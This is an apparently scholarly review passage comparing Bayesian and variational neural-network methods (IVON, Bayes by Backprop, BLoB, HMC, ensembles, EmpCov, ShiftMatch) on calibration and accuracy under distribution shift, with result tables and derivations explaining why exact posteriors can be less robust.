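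A ResNet-20 trained with IVON, a variational method, was slightly more accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images than one trained with SGD, so some of IVON's lead on corrupted images may come from producing a better classifier. Separating this effect from the effect of averaging over the posterior would require comparing networks of equal clean accuracy, which Shen and colleagues did not do.

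## Results on natural shift and fine-tuned pretrained models

Most studies of Bayesian methods under natural shift fine-tune a pretrained network, because training a large one from scratch takes too much computation. The variational posterior then often covers only a small part of the network.

### Five tasks from WILDS

Seligmann and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, using WILDS, a collection of datasets whose shifts come from real applications. Five of their tasks are classification tasks.

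| Task | Input and label | Classes | Test data | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Camera-trap photo, animal species | 182 | New camera locations | ResNet-50 |
| FMoW | Satellite image, land use | 62 | Different years | DenseNet-121 |
| RxRx1 | Cell image, genetic treatment | 1,139 | New experimental batches | ResNet-50 |
| CivilComments | Online comment, toxic or not | 2 | The demographic group with the lowest accuracy | DistilBERT |
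| Amazon | Product review, star rating | 5 | New reviewers | DistilBERT |

For the image tasks, Seligmann and colleagues took networks pretrained on ImageNet, gave them a new classification layer with random starting weights, and trained the whole network. Bayes by Backprop, rank-1 variational inference, IVON and the Laplace approximation made only the last layer random, on images and text alike, while Monte Carlo dropout and SWAG covered the whole network. Each of these methods averaged ten sampled networks per prediction. The members of an ensemble all started from the same pretrained weights. Seligmann and colleagues compared the Bayesian methods with an ordinary network and with ensembles, but not with temperature scaling, the simplest remedy for miscalibration.

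### Photographs, satellite images and cells

The table gives accuracy and ECE on the shifted test data. The ensembles have five members, and the satellite figures cover all regions.

| Method | iWildCam accuracy | iWildCam ECE | FMoW accuracy | FMoW ECE | RxRx1 accuracy | RxRx1 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 70.8% | 0.140 | 51.8% | 0.353 | 8.3% | 0.262 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 71.0% | 0.138 | 51.5% | 0.349 | 8.3% | 0.288 |
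| SWAG | 73.3% | 0.117 | 52.0% | 0.327 | 8.6% | 0.301 |
| Laplace | 69.4% | 0.053 | 37.1% | 0.449 | 1.0% | 0.099 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 71.8% | 0.097 | 50.9% | 0.293 | 3.8% | 0.045 |
| Rank-1 variational | 75.0% | 0.078 | 51.2% | 0.328 | 4.3% | 0.078 |
| IVON | 72.5% | 0.088 | 50.5% | 0.348 | 0.3% | 0.009 |
| Deep ensemble | 75.2% | 0.019 | 56.9% | 0.128 | 12.2% | 0.071 |
| Ensemble of SWAG models | 76.2% | 0.033 | 57.0% | 0.124 | 12.6% | 0.085 |

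The ensembles were the most accurate on all three tasks and much better calibrated than any single-solution method on the first two. An ensemble of Bayes by Backprop models had a slightly lower ECE (0.015 and 0.102) than the ordinary ensemble on those two tasks, but it was a little less accurate and had a higher NLL.

Among the single-solution methods, Bayes by Backprop had the lowest ECE on satellite images. On camera traps, it was better calibrated than dropout and SWAG but worse than Laplace, rank-1 variational inference and IVON. Its NLL was higher than the ordinary network's on both camera traps (1.54 against 1.51) and satellite images (4.25 against 3.50). Bayes by Backprop therefore reduced average overconfidence but probably still made some extremely confident mistakes.

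The signed ECE shows that nearly all of these calibration errors were overconfidence. In the satellite region with the lowest accuracy, the ordinary network was right 31% of the time and had a signed error of −0.526, so its average confidence was about 84%. Calculating average confidence this way for other models shows whether it falls when accuracy does.

| Network and task | Accuracy, familiar data | Accuracy, shifted data | Confidence, familiar data | Confidence, shifted data |
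|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, iWildCam | 81.3% | 70.8% | 91.7% | 84.8% |
| Bayes by Backprop, iWildCam | 81.6% | 71.8% | 89.1% | 81.1% |
| Ordinary, RxRx1 | 10.5% | 8.3% | 33.7% | 34.5% |
| Deep ensemble, RxRx1 | 15.6% | 12.2% | 18.2% | 18.3% |

On new cameras, accuracy fell by about 10 points for both Bayes by Backprop and the ordinary network, while confidence fell by 8.0 points for Bayes by Backprop and 6.9 for the ordinary network. Random weights in the last layer therefore made confidence respond slightly better to the shift. But 2.6 of the 3.7 points separating the two networks' confidence on new cameras were already there on familiar ones. On cell images, accuracy fell, but neither the ordinary network nor the ensemble became less confident. The ensemble was better calibrated there because it was more accurate and less confident on all the data.

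The variational methods failed on the cell images. IVON's accuracy was 0.3%, compared with 0.09% for random guessing. Its NLL of 7.21 was worse than the 7.04 of a model that gives all 1,139 classes the same probability, so its low ECE of 0.009 doesn't mean its predictions were useful. Seligmann and colleagues tried narrower priors for Bayes by Backprop, which lowered accuracy further, and a KL penalty at a fifth of its normal weight, which raised accuracy only from 3.8% to 4.6%. Overpruning may be part of the cause, since the last layer has about 2.3 million random weights (2,048 inputs for each of the 1,139 classes), but the small gain from the weaker penalty suggests that it is not the whole cause.

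IVON was inconsistent across the three tasks, but Seligmann and colleagues tested their own version of the 2020 algorithm, written a year before Shen and colleagues' 2024 paper appeared. With a ResNet-20 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, their version reached 84.2% accuracy, compared with 92.5% for an ordinary network. Shen and colleagues got 92.7% from IVON with the same design. Seligmann and colleagues' version also took about three to seven times as long to train as an ordinary network on the WILDS tasks, and it often diverged with wide priors. The WILDS results probably understate what the current version can do.

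Networks lost much accuracy on the shifted test images of a sixth classification dataset, Camelyon17, but the loss disappeared when batch normalisation used the statistics of the test images instead of those recorded in training. This shows how easily one can mistake the effect of another cause for an effect of uncertainty about the weights. Seligmann and colleagues therefore left the dataset out of their main comparison.

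### Comments and reviews

Fine-tuned language models gave almost the opposite result. For the comments, the table shows the group with the lowest accuracy.

| Method | Comments, accuracy | Comments, ECE | Reviews, accuracy | Reviews, ECE | Reviews, NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 42.0% | 0.353 | 65.5% | 0.067 | 0.815 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 32.6% | 0.417 | 65.7% | 0.020 | 0.789 |
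| SWAG | 44.8% | 0.197 | 63.9% | 0.032 | 0.840 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 53.7% | 0.362 | 69.5% | 0.154 | 0.898 |
| Rank-1 variational | 54.0% | 0.373 | 69.5% | 0.173 | 0.923 |
| IVON | 48.0% | 0.421 | 66.1% | 0.053 | 0.794 |
| Deep ensemble | 41.9% | 0.349 | 65.9% | 0.058 | 0.800 |
| Ensemble of Bayes by Backprop models | 52.5% | 0.338 | 70.9% | 0.105 | 0.748 |

Bayes by Backprop and its rank-1 relative, which are meant to lower confidence on unfamiliar data, were clearly the most accurate single models. But they were no better calibrated than the ordinary network on the comments, and they were more than twice as overconfident on the reviews.

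Seligmann and colleagues tested two explanations for the gain in accuracy. The first was that Bayes by Backprop regularises less than ordinary training. Reducing the ordinary network's weight decay improved its accuracy, but Bayes by Backprop stayed ahead. The second was that the gain comes from treating only the last layer as random, but last-layer versions of dropout and SWAG did about as well as the ordinary network, so the cause remains unknown. IVON was less accurate than Bayes by Backprop, which led them to suspect that natural gradients work poorly for transformers. Later work, described below, has fine-tuned much larger transformers with IVON without losing accuracy.

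Average results on the comments also hid a failure in the worst group. Over all comments, the ordinary network was 91.6% accurate with an ECE of 0.012, but in the worst group its accuracy was below 50% and its confidence was 35 points too high. SWAG had by far the lowest ECE in that group, but it was underconfident by 15 points over all comments, so its advantage came mostly from lowering its confidence everywhere.

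Ensembles of ordinary networks gave almost no gain on text. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning is largely responsible. All members start close together in weight space and probably end up around the same peak of the posterior, so their predictions are similar and averaging them helps little.

This cannot be the full explanation, because the image ensembles worked well even though their members also started from one pretrained network and differed only in how the last layer was initialised. Seligmann and colleagues rule out the amount of training as the cause, since the camera-trap networks trained for 97,000 steps and the comment classifiers for 84,000. But the learning rate for the comments was a third of that for the camera traps, so the text models may have moved less far from their starting point. DistilBERT was also the only language model in the study, and the effect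 may be specific to it. The ensemble of Bayes by Backprop models was an exception on reviews, where it had the lowest NLL of any method.

### Questions about images

The group that developed CVP, the variance-propagation method, had earlier used IVON to fine-tune whole networks. In *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction*, Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues (2025) trained ViLT and two sizes of BEiT-3 on VQAv2, where a model answers questions about photographs by choosing from 3,129 answers. IVON lengthened training by 0.8% to 4.2%. The results below are for the large BEiT-3, with coverage measured at 1% error.

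| Method | Forward passes | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after vector scaling | Coverage | Coverage after vector scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1 | 78.6% | 0.039 | 0.016 | 32.2% | 34.5% |
| IVON, mean network | 1 | 79.0% | 0.035 | 0.013 | 35.4% | 36.2% |
| AdamW with dropout | 64 | 78.4% | 0.018 | 0.008 | 34.5% | 36.1% |
| IVON, 64 samples | 64 | 78.9% | 0.018 | 0.007 | 37.1% | 37.8% |

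Vector scaling is similar to temperature scaling but fits a separate factor and offset for each answer. Wieczorek and colleagues used it because their models apply a sigmoid to each answer separately, so a single temperature cannot change the ranking of confidences. Applied to the AdamW network, vector scaling gave a slightly lower ECE than averaging 64 IVON samples, with a small fraction of the computation. Combining the two methods gave the best results. Applying vector scaling to both models reduced IVON's lead in coverage from 4.9 points to 3.3.

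Part of that lead comes from a new confidence score. Wieczorek and colleagues take the average probability of the chosen answer across the sampled networks and subtract the standard deviation. In the earlier example, the sampled probabilities for the unfamiliar and the ambiguous input both average 0.61. For the unfamiliar input (0.99, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.15), the standard deviation is 0.40 by their formula, so the score is 0.21. For the ambiguous input (0.64, 0.62, 0.60 and 0.58), it is 0.03, so the score is 0.58. The score therefore separates two inputs that predictive entropy does not distinguish. On VQAv2, it raised coverage from 36.0% to 37.1%. Because the score is systematically too low as a probability, they use plain averages for ECE.

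Two other methods did as well as IVON or better. An ensemble of three AdamW networks reached 37.0% coverage and 79.5% accuracy with three forward passes. On NLVR2, such an ensemble reached 53.2% coverage with an ECE of 0.009, compared with 49.2% and 0.029 for IVON. The second method trains a small extra network to estimate whether the AdamW model's answer is right. It reached 39.5% coverage and an ECE of 0.011 on VQAv2, but it requires a further training phase.

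To test under distribution shift, Wieczorek and colleagues mixed VQAv2 with AdVQA, a dataset of harder questions about photographs from the same source. They again measured coverage at 1% error.

| Share of AdVQA questions | AdamW | IVON, 64 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32.2% | 37.3% |
| 10% | 25.4% | 30.2% |
| 33% | 11.0% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 6.0% | 10.5% |
| 67% | 2.6% | 6.5% |

Accuracy fell equally fast for both, and IVON stayed better calibrated at every mixture. Its lead stayed between 4 and 5 points, about the same as with no shift. Wieczorek and colleagues suggest that IVON may be fundamentally more robust because its relative advantage grows with the shift, but a steady lead in points is also what one would expect from a model that simply ranks its answers better everywhere.

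The figures also hold only if the user knows the right confidence threshold for the shifted data, because coverage at a fixed error rate is computed with a threshold chosen on the labelled test set. With a threshold chosen on unshifted questions, the error rate on AdVQA would probably exceed 1%. The study reports results for vector scaling and ensembles only on unshifted questions, so it does not show whether IVON keeps its advantage over them under shift.

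### Questions about sounds

*Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* used IVON to fine-tune Qwen2.5-Omni, a model with 3 billion weights, on about 8,000 multiple-choice questions about recordings. The results below average over ten runs and weight every test question equally.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Coverage at 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 80.5% | 15.7% | 0.87 | 41.8% |
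| IVON, mean network | 81.0% | 11.2% | 0.67 | 56.2% |
| IVON, eight samples | 81.0% | 9.5% | 0.61 | 58.4% |

The mean network accounts for most of the improvement and needs only one forward pass. Averaging four or fewer samples could be worse than not averaging. The posterior was extremely cold, with λ set to 10 million, which gives a posterior temperature of about 0.0008. Widening the posterior moderately at prediction time improved calibration further at a small loss of accuracy, but widening it too far made predictions unstable. The study used no shifted data and did not compare the method with temperature scaling or an ensemble.

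### Low-rank adaptation

The audio study changed only a small part of its model, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), now a standard way to fine-tune large language models. LoRA freezes each pretrained weight matrix W₀ and learns a correction made of two thin matrices:

$$W=W_0+BA$$

If W₀ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and the correction has rank 8, B and A together have 65,536 entries, 0.4% of the 16.8 million in W₀. A variational posterior over so few weights is practical even for a model with billions of weights. The posterior describes uncertainty about the correction only, and W₀ stays fixed.

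In *BLoB*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) apply Bayes by Backprop to A and leave B deterministic. B starts at zero so that training begins from the unchanged pretrained model. If B were random too, its noise, multiplied by the random starting values of A, would disturb the model's predictions from the first step. With B fixed, each entry of W is

$$W_{ij}=W_{0,ij}+\sum_{k}B_{ik}A_{kj}$$

Entries in the same column of W share entries of A, so a mean-field posterior over A makes those entries of W correlated, as in the matrix products that Farquhar and colleagues studied. Wang and colleagues prove that, for a suitable prior, the KL penalty for all of W equals the penalty for A alone, which takes far less computation.

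The BLoB paper fine-tuned Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, on six datasets of common-sense questions. Average ECE was 18.1% after ordinary training, 12.1% for BLoB's mean network and 5.1% for BLoB with ten weight samples. All methods used the same settings on every dataset and no validation set. This puts ordinary training at a disadvantage, because it can badly overfit a small dataset without early stopping.

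To test shift, Wang and colleagues took the model trained on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and tested it on the two ARC sets of science questions and on college chemistry and physics questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The average ECE over these four sets was 22.5% for ordinary training, 15.7% for BLoB's mean network, 10.8% for BLoB with ten samples, 10.9% for an ensemble of three ordinary LoRA models and 9.8% for a Laplace approximation. The ensemble, which averaged its members' logits instead of their probabilities, matched BLoB with ten samples, although it had given no clear gain on the unshifted sets.

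IVON can replace the optimiser in LoRA without further changes and makes both A and B random. In an early version, *Variational Low-Rank Adaptation Using IVON*, Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2024) improved on AdamW by 2.8 points in accuracy and 4.6 points in ECE with Llama 2. In the fuller study, *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2 and repeated the shifted tests with five college subjects from MMLU. The MMLU columns below are averages over the subjects.

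| Method | OpenBookQA, ECE | ARC-Challenge, ECE | MMLU, accuracy | MMLU, ECE | MMLU, NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 16.3% | 26.6% | 42.1% | 34.2% | 2.16 |
| Laplace, with correlations | 4.6% | 9.1% | 42.1% | 11.9% | 1.37 |
| Laplace, diagonal | 17.1% | 9.4% | 42.1% | 8.4% | 1.30 |
| BLoB, mean network | 7.3% | 14.9% | 41.2% | 16.2% | 1.33 |
| BLoB, ten samples | 3.8% | 9.3% | 39.6% | 12.0% | 1.29 |
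| IVON, mean network | 9.8% | 18.1% | 42.4% | 13.1% | 1.29 |
| IVON, ten samples | 7.6% | 14.9% | 41.8% | 12.0% | 1.27 |

Every variational method was far better calibrated than AdamW. IVON was more accurate than BLoB, but BLoB had about half the ECE on the unshifted sets (5.4% against 10.1% over all six), so the claim by Cong and colleagues that the two have comparable calibration is generous. On MMLU the differences between the Bayesian methods were small. A model that gives each of the four possible answers a probability of 0.25 has an NLL of 1.39. The Bayesian models, at 1.27 to 1.37, did only slightly better than that, and AdamW did much worse.

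The diagonal Laplace approximation had the highest ECE on familiar questions and the lowest on MMLU. On OpenBookQA, its ECE was similar to AdamW's but its NLL was less than half as high (0.61 against 1.32), which suggests that it was underconfident there. Its low ECE on MMLU may therefore come from low confidence in general, like the success of variational inference on shifted digits in the 2019 benchmark.

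On MMLU, IVON's mean network had almost all of IVON's advantage over AdamW, and averaging over the posterior added little. Averaging lowered the ECE from 13.1% to 12.0%, with standard errors of one to two points for each subject, and the NLL from 1.29 to 1.27. Multiplying λ by 5 at prediction time, which narrows the posterior, left the ECE almost unchanged at 12.1% and raised accuracy from 41.8% to 42.9%.

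The pruning step in their method may explain part of this. After training, Cong and colleagues set to zero the 10% of LoRA weights with the largest posterior variance. Pruning a small share of the weights this way clearly improved calibration on the unshifted sets, and sometimes accuracy. But the pruned weights are the ones that should make sampled networks disagree about unfamiliar inputs. In the two-feature classifier, pruning would remove the second weight, cut the logit variance of the unfamiliar input from 16.09 to 0.09 and raise its confidence from 0.75 back to 0.95. Cong and colleagues compared pruning strengths only on unshifted questions, so the effect of pruning under shift is unknown.

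Neither BLoB nor IVON-LoRA includes temperature scaling as a baseline in its main comparisons. This matters because AdamW's predictions were close to saturation. If nearly all its calibration error was overconfidence, its average confidence fell by 22 points, from about 98% on OpenBookQA to 76% on MMLU, while its accuracy fell by 40. The confidence of IVON's mean network fell by 37 points, from about 93% to 56%. IVON seems to respond better to shift, but temperature scaling can produce a similar effect. With two answers, logit gaps of 6 and 3 give confidences of 0.998 and 0.953, which are 4.5 points apart. Dividing the logits by 2 gives 0.953 and 0.818, which are 13.5 points apart. A temperature fitted on OpenBookQA would therefore have made AdamW's confidence fall more on MMLU, possibly by enough to close much of the gap to the variational methods.

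## Why a more exact posterior can be less robust

Sampling from the weight posterior itself can do worse under shift than using a variational approximation. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) found this on corrupted images, using far more computation than any practical method could. The approximation alone therefore doesn't seem to explain why variational posteriors fail under shift.

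### Sampling with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape where lower ground means higher posterior probability. It draws each sample in three steps.

1. Draw a random momentum m for every weight from a standard Gaussian.
2. Move the particle a fixed distance in many small steps of size Δ. In each step, the slope of the landscape changes the momentum, and the momentum changes the weights:

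$$m\leftarrow m+\tfrac{\Delta}{2}\nabla\log p(w\mid D),\qquad w\leftarrow w+\Delta\,m,\qquad m\leftarrow m+\tfrac{\Delta}{2}\nabla\log p(w\mid D)$$

3. Accept the end point w′, with momentum m′, with the probability below, and otherwise keep the old weights:

$$\min\left\{1,\;\frac{p(w'\mid D)}{p(w\mid D)}\,\exp\!\left(\tfrac12\|m\|^2-\tfrac12\|m'\|^2\right)\right\}$$

The intractable p(D) cancels in this ratio and does not affect the gradient, so there is no need to compute it. The third step corrects the errors from moving in finite steps. If the chain of samples runs long enough, its draws come from the exact posterior.

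Each small step needs the gradient over the whole training set. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues used a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and each sample took 70,248 steps, or about an hour on 512 specialised processors. They ran three chains from different starting points, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240. The whole run took as much computation as 60 million passes through the data, compared with 500 for one ordinary network.

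The method also needs a likelihood that does not change from step to step, so they trained without data augmentation and replaced batch normalisation. They also used only 40,960 of the 50,000 training images so that the data would divide evenly among the processors. They applied the same restrictions to the other methods, which explains why the SGD network in their comparison was only 83.4% accurate on clean images. Shen and colleagues' ResNet-20, trained in the normal way, reached 91.9%.

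### Better on clean images, worse on corrupted ones

The table gives accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 and the average accuracy over all corruptions and strengths. The last column shows how often each method chose the same class as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) on the corrupted images. For HMC, it compares one chain with the other two. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds noise to minibatch gradient steps and leaves out the accept-or-reject step. The cyclical samplers add momentum to SGLD and use a learning rate that repeatedly rises and falls.

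| Method | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Same class as HMC, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 83.4% | 71.0% | 72.0% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 75.5% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% | 78.0% |
| Cyclical sampler | 89.6% | 76.4% | 80.9% |
| Cyclical sampler with preconditioning | 87.5% | 73.4% | 79.7% |
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 86.0% |

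On clean images, HMC had higher accuracy and log-likelihood than the ensemble of 50, but its predictions were somewhat underconfident. The ensemble and mean-field inference were better calibrated.

On corrupted images, HMC had the lowest accuracy of all the methods. On average it was level with a single SGD network, but it was behind at high corruption strengths. The gap was largest on pixelated images, where HMC was 44% accurate at the highest strength and the SGD network was 69% accurate. HMC's log-likelihood was also poor, while its ECE results were mixed. Mean-field inference was much more accurate than HMC, although its predictions matched HMC's less often than those of any other Bayesian method. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues suggest that good results on corrupted data, such as those of variational inference in the 2019 benchmark, may be a sign of a poor approximation to the posterior.

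HMC was still good at recognising unfamiliar classes, although it often misclassified noisy images from the classes it was trained on. The probability that it gave a CIFAR-10 image higher confidence than a house number was 88.1%, against 85.3% for the ensemble.

A smaller experiment on MNIST digits suggested why. With strong noise added, an SGD network classified nearly 60% of the images correctly, and a single network sampled by HMC only about 20%. Each sampled network fits the training data less closely than an SGD network does. Averaging many of them makes up for this on clean images but not on noisy ones. Lowering the posterior temperature to 0.001, which concentrated the samples on weights that fit the data well, closed the gap, but changing the width of the prior did not.

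Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues expected cold posteriors to help on CIFAR-10 too, and a follow-up study tested this at a temperature of 0.01. The cold posterior improved accuracy on noisy images but did worse on brightened MNIST digits, and the average over all corruptions hardly changed on either dataset.

### A pixel that is always black

The follow-up, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, traces the failure to weights that the training data leave undetermined. Handwritten digits in MNIST have black corners, so some pixels are zero in every training image. Let v be the weight that connects such a pixel to a unit in the first hidden layer, and let u stand for all the other weights. The network multiplies v by zero on every training image, so the likelihood depends only on u. If the prior treats v as independent of u, Bayes'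 theorem gives

$$p(u,v\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid u)\,p(u)}{p(D)}\;p(v)$$

The posterior for v is exactly its prior, however many images there are.

Ordinary training with weight decay instead shrinks v towards zero, because the gradient of the loss with respect to v is zero and only weight decay acts on it. The trained network then ignores the pixel even if it lights up in a test image.

Fog affects sampled networks through pixels that were always black in training. Suppose that there are 200 such pixels, that the prior on each weight has a standard deviation of 0.1, and that fog raises each pixel to an intensity of 0.5. Together the pixels add a random number with variance 200 × 0.5² × 0.1² = 0.5 to the input of every hidden unit. This number has a standard deviation of 0.71 and is unrelated to the digit in the image.

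### Lower confidence or lower accuracy

The second feature of the two-feature classifier was a pixel of this kind, and turning it on lowered the confidence from 0.95 to 0.75. In a linear binary model, such a pixel can only lower confidence, because its undetermined weight has a mean of zero and so doesn't change the mean logit or the predicted class. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues prove the corresponding result for linear regression, where the average prediction matches the single best model's and only the uncertainty grows.

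In a deep network, the noise passes through nonlinear units, so its effects no longer cancel on average. Suppose that a ReLU unit has an input of 0 on a clean image, and that the logit of a two-class network is 1 minus 10 times the unit's output. The clean image then has a logit of 1, and the first class has a probability of 0.73. Now a lit pixel adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the unit's input. In half of the sampled networks the noise is negative, the unit's output stays at 0, and the probability of the first class remains 0.73. In the other half the unit switches on, and the probability falls to about 0.10 on average. The average over all the sampled networks is 0.42, so the prediction changes to the second class. If the unit were linear, the average would be 0.54 and the prediction would stay the same.

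Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues prove that, for ReLU networks with bounded weights, a bright enough pixel makes almost every sampled network choose a class that depends only on the network's weights, not on the image. The averaged prediction is then nearly the same for every image, and accuracy falls to chance.

A classifier stays calibrated under shift only if its confidence falls as far as its accuracy. In experiments with a small convolutional network on corrupted CIFAR-10, HMC had better log-likelihood and ECE on average than a single network, but at high corruption strengths it did much worse than an ensemble of ten networks on both measures. Under the strongest impulse noise and blockiness, it also did worse than the single network on both.

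### Pixels that always move together

Few images have pixels that are always black, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph are nearly equal. Suppose that two pixels x₁ and x₂ were exactly equal in every training image. Their contribution to a hidden unit is

$$w_1x_1+w_2x_2=\frac{w_1+w_2}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2}+\frac{w_1-w_2}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}$$

The second product is zero throughout training, so the data determine the sum of the weights but not their difference. If the two weights have independent Gaussian priors of equal width, their scaled sum and difference are also independent, and the earlier argument applies with the difference in place of v. Weight decay sets the difference to zero, but its posterior is the same as its prior, so noise that makes the pixels unequal disturbs every sampled network.

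The same holds for any linear combination of inputs that stays constant in training. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues checked this on MNIST by splitting the training images into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. Along the directions with almost no variation, the sampled first-layer weights were distributed almost exactly as in the prior, while the ordinary network's weights were close to zero. Adding noise in the 50 directions of least variation made HMC's predictions much worse but hardly affected the ordinary network's. Noise in the 50 directions of greatest variation affected both about equally.

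A convolutional layer applies the same weights to every small patch of an image, so a single black pixel does no harm, and only dependencies that hold within all patches matter. Noise breaks all of these dependencies, while moving a digit sideways leaves its patches almost unchanged. Consistent with this, HMC was most competitive on digits that were moved, rotated or resized, and weakest on noise, fog and brightness. It also did worse under natural shift. A convolutional network trained on handwritten digits was nearly 20 points less accurate on photographed house numbers with HMC than with ordinary training.

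Deeper layers can have the same problem if a hidden unit outputs zero on all the training data and a corrupted image activates it. Very small training sets leave many more directions undetermined. With 50 training digits, HMC reached 53.4% accuracy on ordinary test digits, compared with 66.4% for a single network, but with 1,000 digits they were level.

### What mean-field inference inherits

If a pixel is always black in the training data, only the KL penalty acts on its weight v, so a converged mean-field posterior returns v to the prior. It is then as vulnerable as the exact posterior when that pixel is no longer black at test time.

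For the two equal pixels, treating the weights as independent helps. Suppose that the prior's standard deviation is 1 and that the loss has a curvature of 99 along the scaled sum of the weights. The exact posterior then has a variance of 0.01 for the scaled sum and 1 for the scaled difference. Half of the curvature falls on each weight, so the best mean-field variance is 1/(1 + 49.5) ≈ 0.02 for each. The scaled difference therefore also has a variance of about 0.02, 50 times smaller than in the exact posterior. A Gaussian that included the covariances would reproduce the exact posterior here, including its sensitivity to noise. Mean-field inference approximates the posterior poorly because its variance for the difference is too small, but that smaller variance also protects it from some kinds of corruption.

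Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues compared the three approaches using a fully connected network on MNIST:

| Method | Clean | Gaussian noise | Resized | Brightness | Stripe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.5% | 70.6% | 77.6% | 50.6% | 34.1% |
| Mean-field inference | 97.9% | 62.5% | 70.5% | 68.9% | 47.7% |
| HMC | 98.2% | 43.2% | 69.5% | 22.3% | 34.8% |

Under Gaussian noise, mean-field inference fell between ordinary training and HMC, as the argument predicts. The argument does not explain why mean-field inference beat ordinary training on brightness and stripes.

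Stopping training before convergence can also hide the problem. In IVON, a weight whose input is always zero has zero gradient, so every new curvature estimate is zero and the running average h can only decay from its starting value. With h₀ at 0.5, a weight decay of 0.0002 and 50,000 training images, the weight's standard deviation after 200,000 steps is about 0.017, while the prior's is 0.316. IVON's robustness on corrupted images may therefore come partly from a posterior that has not had time to widen.

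Deep ensembles, SWAG and Monte Carlo dropout avoid most of the problem because they all start from networks trained with weight decay.

### Priors that follow the data

If the prior is what remains in the undetermined directions, a narrower prior in those directions should help. The EmpCov prior of Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues gives the weights entering each first-layer unit the distribution

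$$p(w)=\mathcal N\bigl(0,\;\alpha\Sigma+\epsilon I\bigr)$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, α sets the overall width and ε is a small constant. For the two equal pixels, each with a variance of 1, the prior variance is 2α + ε for the scaled sum of the weights and only ε for the difference. The prior uses the training images but not their labels.

With a convolutional network on MNIST, EmpCov raised HMC's accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3%, and under impulse noise from 90.7% to 96.5%. On CIFAR-10, HMC with EmpCov was the only version of HMC that consistently matched deep ensembles on log-likelihood and ECE, but it was less accurate than a single network on low-contrast images. EmpCov also failed to help when ten pixels revealed the label in training but not in testing, because it allows large weights on pixels that vary a lot.

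Fog and brightness corruptions on MNIST needed a separate remedy. Adding a constant c to every pixel changes the output of a convolutional filter by c times the sum of its weights. With a second prior that favours filters whose weights sum to nearly zero, HMC matched or beat a single network on every MNIST corruption except impulse noise and edge detection. This prior did not help against Gaussian noise. Each prior fixes the weakness it was designed for, and a user has to guess which corruptions will occur.

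### ShiftMatch

Wang and Aitchison (2022), in *Robustness to Corruption in Pre-trained Bayesian Neural Networks*, leave the prior alone and correct the test data. Their method, ShiftMatch, gives each layer's features on a batch of test images the mean and covariance that the features had in training:

$$\tilde H_{\text{test}}\,C_{\text{test}}^{-1/2}\,C_{\text{train}}^{1/2}+M_{\text{train}}$$

Here H̃ holds the test features minus their mean, the two C matrices are the covariances, and M is the training mean. For example, suppose a feature had mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in training but has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 on foggy images. A value of 2.5 then becomes (2.5 − 2)/0.5 = 1. In a convolutional network, ShiftMatch matches the correlations between positions in the image, separately for each channel.

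The transformation does not change the training features or, therefore, the posterior, so Wang and Aitchison could reuse the HMC samples released by Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues. The table shows the accuracy gains, in percentage points, on CIFAR-10 images at the strongest corruption. The first column is for a simpler correction that matches only each channel's mean and variance.

| Method | Mean and variance only | ShiftMatch |
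|---|---|---|
| SGD | +8.2 | +13.1 |
| Deep ensemble | +10.6 | +12.4 |
| HMC | +21.9 | +24.6 |

Correcting the test features raised HMC's accuracy twice as much as the ensemble's, after which the two were similarly accurate. This supports the explanation that undetermined weights make HMC less robust, since HMC should then benefit most when test features resemble training features again. Most of HMC's gain came from the simpler correction, so changes in the mean and spread of the features seem to have caused most of its loss in accuracy.

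Calibration did not improve as much. The ordinary ensemble still had the lowest ECE, although HMC with ShiftMatch was more accurate. Wang and Aitchison suggest that ECE may be unfair to accurate models, because few of their predictions fall in the middle confidence bins, so the estimates there are noisy. But ECE weights each bin by the number of predictions in it, so nearly empty bins can add little.

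The comparison with EmpCov is also uneven, because ShiftMatch needs statistics from a batch of test images with similar corruption. These statistics are unavailable when there is only one test image, and the gains were smaller when half of the batch was clean.

### Whether the chains had converged

This matters for variational inference only if the HMC samples represent the posterior. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues checked this with the R̂ statistic, which compares the variance of the samples pooled from all chains with the average variance within each chain. It is close to 1 if every chain covers the same range. On clean CIFAR-10 test images, R̂ was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities. It was much larger for many individual weights, so the chains were sampling different regions of weight space while making similar predictions.

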